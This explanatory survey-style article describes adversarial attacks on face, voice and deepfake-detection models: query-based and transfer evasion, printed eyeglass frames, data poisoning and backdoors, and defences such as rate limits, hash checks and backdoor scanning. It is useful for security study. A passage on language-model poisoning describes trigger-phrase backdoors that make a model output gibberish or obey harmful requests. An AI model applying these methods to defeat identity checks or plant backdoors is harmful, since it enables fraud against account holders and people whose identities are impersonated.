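
These explanations overlap but differ on what would make a network robust. Enough extra data would do it if Schmidt and colleagues are right, but Ilyas and colleagues' explanation implies that more data of the same kind may not help, because non-robust features really do predict the label and more examples would confirm that they do. On the strongest geometric view, any classifier that still makes some errors has adversarial examples, however much data it has learned from. The gains from generated images are evidence against this view, because robustness rose while the number of pixels stayed the same.

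Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples. These networks have learned nothing from any dataset, so the useful patterns in data that Ilyas and colleagues describe cannot explain them. Geometry and near-linearity can, but they don't obviously explain the relabelling experiment, in which perturbations taught a new network to recognise unaltered images of dogs.

Superposition might also explain that result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, which a new network can learn from. They disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about where the brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. A decisive test would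 be to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing its data and check whether the attacks fail, but in 2025 Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to do this.

Salvatore and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues for another reason. If non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, a robust network would only need to ignore those features. But in Salvatore's measurements, the entire region for each class shrinks in a robust network. This evidence is weaker than it appears because of how the regions were measured.

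Research from 2025 and 2026 makes it less likely that adversarial examples have a single cause. Some exploit bugs in the model while others use real patterns in the data, and attacks succeed whether the final layer has heavy superposition or very little. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so removing one cause may leave the next one exposed.

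## Attacks by someone who cannot see inside the model

A bank or verification company keeps its model's parameters private, so an outsider cannot compute the gradient directly. The attacker can instead query the model and estimate from its answers which changes to the input help. The attacker can also compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker holds, and rely on the example transferring to the target.

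### Queries that return a score

Some services return a score with every answer. An attacker could change one pixel value, see how the score moves, and repeat this for every other value, but a single gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image would take more than 150,000 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. They added a random pattern to the image, then subtracted the same pattern, and compared the two scores. Many such pairs give an estimate of the gradient:

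g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the probability the model gives to the class the attacker wants, the uᵢ are n random patterns, and σ is a small step size. A pattern counts positively if it raises the probability and negatively if it lowers it. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with g in place of the true gradient.

The attacker's estimate of the gradient can be rough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of gradient values is enough for success rates above 70%.

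The 2018 experiments gave the attacker the hard task of making an ImageNet network assign each image to one randomly chosen wrong class while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. When the attacker could see the probabilities of all classes, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. The second attack starts from an image of the target class, because otherwise the network's output would not include that class, and gradually blends in the original image.

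### Queries that return only a decision

A face check may return only "accepted" or "rejected". For models that give just a label, Ilyas and colleagues built a replacement score by adding random noise to the image and counting how often the model still returned the label the attacker wanted. The attack still succeeded on 90% of images, but because each count takes many queries, the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

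Many newer methods search for the decision boundary directly. For a direction v, they define

g(v) = the smallest r for which the model misclassifies x + r · v

and look for the direction with the smallest g(v). A binary search finds the boundary along one direction. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. The attacker then reverses the direction for a block of pixels, keeps the reversal if the boundary is now closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. The attack has succeeded once the distance is within the perturbation budget.

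Liu and colleagues reduced the number of queries this search needs. Their method derives the first direction from the frequencies in the image, which takes no queries. It then treats neighbouring values that move the same way as one unit, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. With 50 queries per image, its success rate against ResNet-50, a standard image network, was 32.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

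The number of queries fell from millions to 50 partly because Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong class, which made the task easier than the one in 2018. An impostor who must match one particular customer faces a task closer to the 2018 one. The lower counts are the better guide for attacks on a deepfake detector, which has only two classes.

### Making queries expensive

Rate limits can make a query attack very slow, but they do not stop it. In an example from OWASP's *Input threats*, 10,000 queries at one a minute take about 167 hours. At that rate, the median attack of 2018 would take eight days with full scores and five years with labels alone, while a 50-query attack would finish within the hour. An attacker can also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts.

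Hiding the scores forces the attacker to use label-only methods. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, consider score-based attacks easy to defend against, since the operator can truncate the scores or add noise to them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes them as the harder kind to defend against. The difference probably depends on whether customers need accurate scores. A bank's app can do without them, but a company that sells face matching to banks may have to supply them so each bank can set its own threshold.

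A third defence looks for series of similar queries, since an attacker sends many slightly different versions of one image. Blacklight, one such system, cuts each query into short segments, fingerprints each one, and compares the fingerprints with those of all earlier queries. It can mistake an innocent series, such as stills from a security camera, for an attack. A customer who retakes a selfie five times would produce a similar series.

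To reduce false alarms, Lee and colleagues added a second test that checks whether the scores are correlated over time, as they are in an attack, where each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Their system detected every attack in their tests, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. A 6% rate would still mean many false alarms for a service with millions of honest users. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight with queries that were close to one another but had different fingerprints, and Blacklight detected none of the attacks by Liu and colleagues.

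Failed attempts may limit a fraudster most, because an operator can lock an account after a few rejected selfies. Some attacks try to avoid rejections by making many more harmless queries. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the most effective earlier attack of this type makes about 10 million queries for every 1,000 that are rejected.

### Computing the example on a surrogate

An attacker who already has a suitable surrogate model can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target, so neither rate limits nor monitoring can catch the preparation. An attacker who lacks a surrogate can train one on the target's outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) first demonstrated this against a remotely hosted network.

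Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained automatically from data the researchers uploaded. They could see only its labels. The attack had four steps:

1. Collect a few inputs, in one version 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the results.
3. Move each input a little in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, which adds new inputs near the decision boundary, and ask the target to label those too.
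4. Repeat the training and the additions, then compute adversarial examples on the surrogate.

Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 drawings into 6,400 inputs. The surrogate read only 67% of digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on it fooled MetaMind's classifier. With a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits, the success rate was 84.24%. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3. The researchers also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, with success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that this took label queries for only 800 inputs.

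The surrogate's architecture may matter more than Papernot and colleagues thought when they concluded that it matters little. In their tests, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and the highest rate came from a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing the training data.

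For a long time, attacks transferred between large image networks much less well than these early results suggest. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred methods under the same conditions, with 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the success rates of four attacks computed on ResNet-50, first against ResNet-50 itself and then against two networks the attacker had not seen. Of those two, VGG-16 is an older network of a broadly similar type to ResNet-50, and the vision transformer has a quite different design.

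| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack, any wrong class | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Randomly transformed copies (OPS), any wrong class | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Transformed copies (L2T), one chosen class | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

The basic attack overfits to ResNet-50 by exploiting quirks that other networks lack. Momentum steadies the search by carrying over part of each earlier step. The stronger methods compute the gradient on many altered copies of the image, such as resized, rotated or warped ones, and combine the results. A perturbation that works on all the copies depends less on the quirks of one network.

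These rates are somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the target would have misclassified without the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that the common practice of using a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate can overestimate transfer. Even so, a rate of 90.6% against a very different network means that keeping the model secret is weak protection when any error is enough for the attacker. This applies to deepfake detectors, and a separate study has tested transfer across 60 of them.

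The last row is the closer comparison for an impostor who needs to match one particular person, though a face matcher compares embeddings instead of choosing among 1,000 classes. The same attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time against a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Through a camera, a codec or a loudspeaker

All these results assume that the model receives exactly the file the attacker made, but fraudsters often have to send their input through something that changes it. A camera adds blur, glare and noise, and software then crops and rotates the face. A codec, which compresses images, video or sound, discards fine detail that people rarely notice, and small perturbations consist largely of such detail. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and the room adds echoes.

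Printing and scanning can introduce errors much larger than the perturbation itself. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed whole-face perturbations that fooled a face recogniser every time when the images were supplied as digital files. These perturbations changed each pixel by 1.7 brightness steps on average, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps.

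Shifting a perturbed image by one pixel can be enough to remove almost all of the perturbation's effect. On the invented linear detector in the previous section, a computed perturbation of 8/255 lowered the score by 4.72. If the perturbed image moves one pixel to the left, each change is multiplied by the weight next to the one it was computed for. Assuming the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the perturbation then typically moves the score by only about 0.012, no more than random noise would.

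Expectation over transformation deals with this by including the distortions in the calculation. The attacker solves

maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over random distortions t

where t might shift, rotate, darken or compress the image. At each step the attacker draws several distortions, computes the gradient through each of them, and follows the average. Changes that help under only one distortion largely cancel out, and changes that help under most of them remain. Vassilev and colleagues describe the aim as making adversarial examples survive real-world changes such as a different angle or viewpoint.

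An attack that has to survive a camera generally needs a larger and more visible change. If the attacker of the linear detector averages over nine positions (the original and a shift of one pixel in each of eight directions), the perturbation lowers the score by about 1.29 in every position. To bring the deepfake's score of +3 down to zero, the budget must rise from just over 5/255 to about 19/255. Real networks respond more smoothly to shifts, so the attack would usually lose less of its effect. The method also depends on how closely the attacker's simulated distortions match the real ones.

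### The eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues confined the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The frames could carry strong colours without looking like an attack, so the perturbation did not have to be faint. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and fixed it to real frames.

They found the colours by following the gradient. They used one pattern for many photographs of the wearer and moved the frames slightly at random at every step, an early form of averaging over distortions. They penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that the printer could not reproduce.

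The attack was white-box. The targets were two networks that the researchers had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose. When the aim was only to avoid recognition, called dodging, they succeeded in at least 97% of photographs in five of six tests. The sixth reached 80%, and only with larger frames. Results were more mixed when the aim was to pass for a particular person:

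| Network | Wearer and target | Success rate | Success rate with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man of 41 as Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Woman of 24 as a male colleague | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Man of 24 as Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man of 41 as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman of 24 as Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man of 24 as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

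The last column counts an impersonation only if the network was at least 85% or 90% confident, depending on the network. This is the relevant column for a real face check, and two of the six impersonations failed completely at this threshold. The networks also had to choose among the people they were trained to recognize, which is an easier test for an impostor than a comparison with one customer's portrait.

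The researchers also ran a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise the same 10 people. The service returned its top three guesses with scores. All four impersonations succeeded, taking between 25 and 134 queries on average. The program tried frames in batches of 25, so the easiest case apparently needed only the first random batch. The researchers added these frames digitally and never printed them.

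### Later physical tests

Two years later, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, improved the frames with a generator trained on pictures of real eyeglasses. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), commercial systems have been harder to fool with such flat accessories, and anti-spoofing checks can detect the accessories. Textured masks computed from a three-dimensional model of the face did better, evading four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests.

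Several recent tests concern dodging. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch computed from queries alone. In most video frames, the recogniser rated the wearer as more similar to unrelated people than to themselves, and the patch also fooled a second model. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) put the patch on a phone screen and used surrogate models to attack commercial services and a real camera. Dodging could help a fraudster whose face is on a list of known offenders, but it does not give access to someone else's account.

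According to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), attacks designed for ordinary cameras transfer poorly to near-infrared face recognition because it filters out most of the colours they rely on.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a theatre illusion in which a reflection seems to float in the air. It places the reflection between the face and the camera, so the attacker does not need to wear anything special. The paper reports high success rates against five open-source face recognisers and shows that the attack can evade presentation attack detection at the same time. These results are weaker evidence that the attack would work on a bank's system, which may combine several private models and look for other signs of fraud. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often need special fabrication, equipment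 or a separate computation for each identity.

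## Corrupting a model through its training data

Poisoning, unlike evasion, happens before the model is finished, so the mistakes the attacker wants are already in the model when the operator deploys it.

### A training run inside the attacker's problem

An attacker who wants to poison a classifier chooses a set of training examples P that will end up among the owner's clean data D. The attacker's problem has two levels:

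maximise A(θ*) over the examples P that the attacker can plant,

where θ* = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over D and P

A(θ*) measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for example how often a face matcher accepts the attacker as a particular customer. The second line is the owner's training run. An attacker attempting evasion can test a candidate image by running it through a model once, but an attacker corrupting the training data has to train a new model to test a candidate P exactly, usually without the owner's data or code.

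In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a way to compute where to plant a training point to cause the most errors in a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier. They could do this because the classifier's solution shifts predictably when one training point moves. On handwritten digits, a single planted point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An owner who tested the model would notice damage on that scale.

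Such an exact calculation is not possible for deep networks, and most attacks on them avoid solving the inner problem. The attacker relies on networks learning any rule that holds consistently in their training data, and plants one that has no counterexamples in the clean data.

### Wrong labels and triggers

In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network with a hidden rule, which they called a BadNet. They added a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabelled those images as the class they wanted. The trained network classified ordinary images correctly but misclassified images that carried the trigger. A trigger can be as simple as a 3 × 3 pixel square.

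A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it has an extra input t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. During training, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on t is

Σ tᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the other class, and pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives to the target class. Clean examples have tᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum, so only poisoned examples move this weight, however many clean ones the owner adds. The weight also has no effect on clean inputs, which is why an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. In a real network the trigger shares neurons with other patterns, so this separation is only approximate.

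Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a face recogniser. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and could only add a few pictures, as a member of the data-collection team might. They pasted purple sunglasses onto other people's faces and labelled every picture with the name of one target person. They added 57 such pictures to a clean dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the trained network then identified about 90% of faces wearing those sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on clean faces hardly changed, and other glasses did not activate the backdoor. To make one particular photograph pass as the target, five noisy copies of it were enough in all ten trials.

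The 57 pictures were only about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would add about 12% to the folder of an average person, who had fewer than 470 images. Even that increase might not look suspicious, since some people already had far more pictures than others. The number of pictures needed also depends on the trigger. When the researchers faded the glasses to make the poison harder to spot, 57 pictures were still enough with purple sunglasses, but with large black-framed glasses the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time.

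They also tested real glasses on five volunteers. For two of them, 40 poisoned pictures made a pair of sunglasses work from every angle tested, but for the other three even 200 were not enough. Anyone could wear these ordinary glasses, whereas the printed frames of Sharif and colleagues had to be computed for each wearer.

### Poison with correct labels

Someone inspecting a dataset may notice a stranger's face labeled with the target's name. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using altered images that still appear to match their labels.

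The best-known early example is Poison Frogs, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, t, and starts from an ordinary image, b, of the class that t should be put in. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where φ(x) is the list of features that a network computes from x, and β sets how closely x must resemble b. The result looks like b to a person but has nearly the same features as t. The owner labels it correctly, training extends that class to cover those features, and t falls into it too. One such image was enough when the owner retrained only the last layer of a known network. Training the whole network took about 50.

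Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant than wrong-label ones because a correctly labelled image typically changes the trigger's weight less during training. If the model already gives such an image a 99% probability of belonging to its class, the image contributes only 0.01 to the slope for the trigger's weight under the slope formula, because the prediction nearly matches the label. A wrongly labelled image would contribute 0.99 if the model gave its assigned label a 1% probability.

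Attackers can make a model rely more on the trigger by weakening the image's own content. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines this with the idea behind Poison Frogs. The poisoned images look like the target class, but their features match those of other images that carry the trigger. Such methods generally need a surrogate model and a lot of computation. *Checkerboard* (2026) avoids these requirements by using a trigger from a fixed formula that needs neither a model nor data. It reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with similar limits on how much the image can change.

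### Tampered models

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained, and a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in it. Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of US street signs and then retrained it for another task, as a customer might. The backdoor survived, and the trigger reduced the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average.

A supplier can also edit a model's parameters directly, without poisoned data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes two such edits for face matchers. Shattered Class stops two pictures of a chosen person from matching each other, which could hide that person from a watchlist. Merged Classes makes the matcher treat two people as one, which could let one impersonate the other. The trigger is the person's own face, so the attack requires no accessory or change to the image, and the attacker does not need to know who else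 will be enrolled.

### How much poison, and how to plant it

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. The researchers estimated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

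Researchers simulated a poisoning attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of a public dataset, then training a model on that copy to match pictures to text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, even though the attacker had no control over the captions.

Three older face datasets have the same weakness. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub (about 600 images) and 0.17% of VGG Face (about 4,400). Both counts are well above the 57 images that Chen and colleagues needed, but each image address is tied to a fixed celebrity's name, and the images an attacker could control may be spread over many names. The result is also weak evidence about companies that train on private collections. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning a face model's training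 data often unrealistic because outsiders rarely have access to it.

Attackers can also corrupt text datasets. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many language datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, which copy its articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied, so that the snapshot permanently keeps the edit.

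An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

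The linear example suggests one reason why clean data do so little to dilute a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest another, that larger models learn more from each example. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

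The study gives reason to doubt that a large dataset protects image and voice classifiers by its size alone, but it does not show that 250 pictures or recordings would be enough to corrupt one. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, often in several passes over a much smaller dataset, and a fraudster needs a particular wrong answer rather than gibberish. In experiments on face and voice systems, attackers have needed anything from five pictures to more than half of the examples in one class.

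### Backdoored deepfake detectors

Researchers often train deepfake detectors on a few public datasets, so one poisoned dataset could affect many detectors. In *Poisoned Forgery Face*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a trigger pattern to 10% of the training videos, all of them authentic and correctly labelled. They wanted the detector to treat the pattern as a sign of authenticity, so that it would classify a deepfake carrying it as authentic.

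This is easy with detectors that learn from authentic videos and finished deepfakes. It is harder with those that make their own fakes during training by blending one authentic face into another, or into a shifted copy of itself. The blending carries the trigger over into an image labelled fake, so the model learns opposite lessons about it. Liang and colleagues designed a trigger δ that changes as much as possible when the image shifts:

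maximise the average of ‖T(δ) − δ‖ over small shifts T

The version in the fakes then differs from the version in the authentic faces, and the contradiction is weaker.

The table compares this trigger with the best of five older ones. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a fake with the trigger as more authentic than one without it, so 50% means the trigger has no effect.

| Detector | Source of the fakes in training | Best older trigger | Shift-sensitive trigger |
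|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Finished deepfakes | 99.97% | 99.65% |
| SBI | Its own blends | 68.13% | 84.52% |
| Face X-ray | Its own blends | 72.10% | 79.82% |

These are not success rates, since a fake can look more authentic than other fakes and still be classified as fake. The way a detector makes its training examples also gives some protection, even against a trigger designed to get around that process.

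In *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025), the trigger is a faint pattern that a neural network computes from the image and a secret passcode, so it differs from image to image. Another detector helps train this network to suppress the image's own evidence of being authentic or fake, which makes the trigger more useful to the model under attack. When all the training images were correctly labelled, the backdoor worked on 90% to 98% of images across eight detectors. Wrong passcodes almost always failed to activate it.

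The attacker has to change more of the data than the stated poisoning rate of 5% suggests. To train the detector to ignore wrong passcodes, Yuan and colleagues also put decoy triggers on half of the fake images, which brings the altered share to 30% of the dataset. A dataset's publisher could alter that much, but not an outsider who controls only a few expired domains. In the wrong-label version, the researchers trained detectors to classify authentic faces as fake. That would not help a fraudster pass off a deepfake as real, but it would help someone discredit genuine footage.

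### Liveness and voice checks

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, targeted the liveness check. They chose one image of a face on a screen as the trigger and embedded its features in pictures of live people, with almost no visible change to the pictures. They aimed to make the trained check accept that screen image as live.

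The attack reached 100% success in some tests, but only when the researchers replaced 50% or 60% of the live training images. On a second dataset, the highest reported success rate was 43%, with 80% replaced. Iwamatsu and colleagues call the attack a realistic threat, but somebody who can replace half of the live images practically controls the dataset. The poisoning can also show in the model's performance. In one successful case, the average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%.

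In voice experiments, the success of this kind of attack depends heavily on the model's task. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, used clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards as triggers. They added a click to 0.85% of the training clips and labelled those clips with a target speaker's name. When the model had to identify a speaker from among the 5,994 it had learned, the click made it name the target 97.49% of the time.

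A bank's voice check instead compares the caller's voice with a stored recording of a customer who was probably not in the training data. The backdoor moves the caller's embedding towards the target speaker's, so it helps an attacker only if the customer sounds like the target. When Fortier and colleagues reused a model backdoored for 20 targets and paired each target with the most similar customer, success rates were mostly below 20%. Rates exceeded 90% for several pairs of very similar voices, but these were rare. The clicks were also about as loud as the speech, and the researchers added them digitally instead of playing them in a room.

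This casts doubt on very high success rates reported elsewhere. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), for example, cites an attack that poisoned 1% of the data with converted voices and succeeded 99.94% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of the risk to a bank's voice check unless the victims were absent from the training data. The same probably holds for the 90% that Chen and colleagues achieved, because their recogniser also chose among people in its training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes a "master key" backdoor in the part of the model that computes the embeddings, but an attacker needs access to that part's training to plant it.

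### Checking the data and the model

A provenance check establishes where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Dataset publishers can list each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does. A downloader that compares hashes will reject images swapped in after someone else buys an expired domain. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig already list hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all download tools for them did not check the hashes.

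Strict checking also discards images with harmless changes, such as when a website resizes its pictures. About 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed within roughly five months of its release, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample they examined. More fundamentally, a matching hash proves only that a picture is the one the publisher listed, so it gives no protection if the picture was already poisoned or the publisher is the attacker, as in the scenario Yuan and colleagues describe.

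Filtering looks for suspicious examples in the data. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but this caught none of the poison, which consisted of fairly ordinary faces. Spectral signatures, a more sophisticated filter, looks for outliers among the features that a trained network computes. According to *From Detection to Correction* (2025), it works poorly against subtle backdoors. Any outlier test would also have trouble with the liveness attack, because poison is no longer unusual when half of the live images contain it.

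Backdoor scanning examines the finished model. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others probably has a backdoor. A deepfake detector has only two classes, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The method also assumes that the same pattern works on every image, which isn't true of triggers that vary with each image. *STEP* (2026) looks for triggers in audio using only a speech model's decisions, which would suit a customer who cannot inspect the model.

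Owners can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. They can fine-tune the model on clean data so that it stops responding to the trigger, sometimes after pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) tested both methods on a small face recogniser. Pruning with fine-tuning reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 83% to 11%, and fine-tuning alone reduced it to 3%. The dataset had only 14 images of each person, which made the model especially likely to lose learned behaviour during fine-tuning.

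The same repairs did little to remove backdoors from deepfake detectors. Liang and colleagues tried four standard methods on SBI, and the trigger's score stayed between 81% and 86%. The clean-label backdoor of Yuan and colleagues still succeeded at least 84% of the time against the same four methods. Heavily blurring the input nearly cancelled that trigger, but blurring also degrades the picture and possibly the traces of synthesis that the detector needs.

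### Use in fraud

There appear to be no publicly known cases of fraud that used poisoning. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched LAION-400M and a smaller dataset, CC3M, for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. This evidence is limited because they checked only two datasets and a good backdoor is hard to notice.

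Fraudsters also have practical reasons to avoid poisoning. They would have to plant the data before training, wait for a company to deploy the model, and hope that the backdoor survived any retraining, whereas a deepfake needs no such preparation. Poisoning makes more sense for an insider at a verification company or a supplier of data or models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a malicious data provider could sell triggers to others, who would then need no access to the training data.

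## Perturbed deepfakes against deepfake detectors

A fraudster who cannot poison a deepfake detector can still alter the deepfake to evade it. How much they must alter it depends on which traces the detector uses and whether it would have caught the unaltered version.

### What detectors respond to

Some detectors use cues that a person could also check, such as blinking, head pose, physiological signals and a speaker's mannerisms (Carlini and Farid, 2020, *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*). Forgers can often remove such a cue once they know about it. For example, early deepfakes blinked too little, but forgers can fix that by adding pictures of people with closed eyes to the training data (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021, *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*).

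Most detectors instead use traces that software leaves in the pixels, many of them invisible to people. One such trace is the seam of a face swap, where the new face and the original frame can differ slightly in sharpness, colour or noise. Detectors such as SBI learn to find seams from blends of authentic faces made for training. According to the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), this method generally improves results on unfamiliar datasets by several percentage points. It should help less with fully generated faces, which have no seam.

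Fully synthetic images can contain repeating patterns that are hard to see. Many generators start from a small grid of values and enlarge it in stages, using a fixed rule to fill in new pixels between the old ones. The rule introduces small errors that recur at regular intervals across the image. These errors produce peaks in the image's spectrum, which shows how strongly the image varies at each spacing.

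Such patterns can serve as a fingerprint of the generator. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three families of generator with different fingerprints: generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type; diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps and have largely replaced GANs; and face-swapping tools. A detector that has learned one family's fingerprint may miss deepfakes made by the others.

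A newer approach trains a small classifier on the features of a large model that was pretrained for another task. Examples of such models are CLIP for images and wav2vec 2.0 for speech, which was trained on large amounts of real speech. These features describe real media in general, so the classifier depends less on the quirks of the few generators in its training data.

Video detectors mostly judge one frame at a time, by finding the face, cropping it and classifying the crop. The winners of Facebook's DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) said no other idea had improved their score. Hussain and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced two such detectors and found similar areas in both, including the eyes, lips, teeth and the edges of the face. Detectors that depend on the same areas may share weaknesses.

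### Errors on unfamiliar images and video

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, which is the area under a curve. The curve plots, across all thresholds, the share of fakes the detector catches against the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. The AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen authentic item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate fakes as more authentic than authentic items.

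Detectors do much worse on deepfakes from the internet than on the datasets that researchers build. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, many of them through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The best open-source video detector had an AUC of 0.96 on the data in its original paper and 0.63 on the new material. The best audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.58, and the best image detector from 0.94 to 0.56. The paper reports average falls of 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video, though its scores for individual video detectors imply about 41%.

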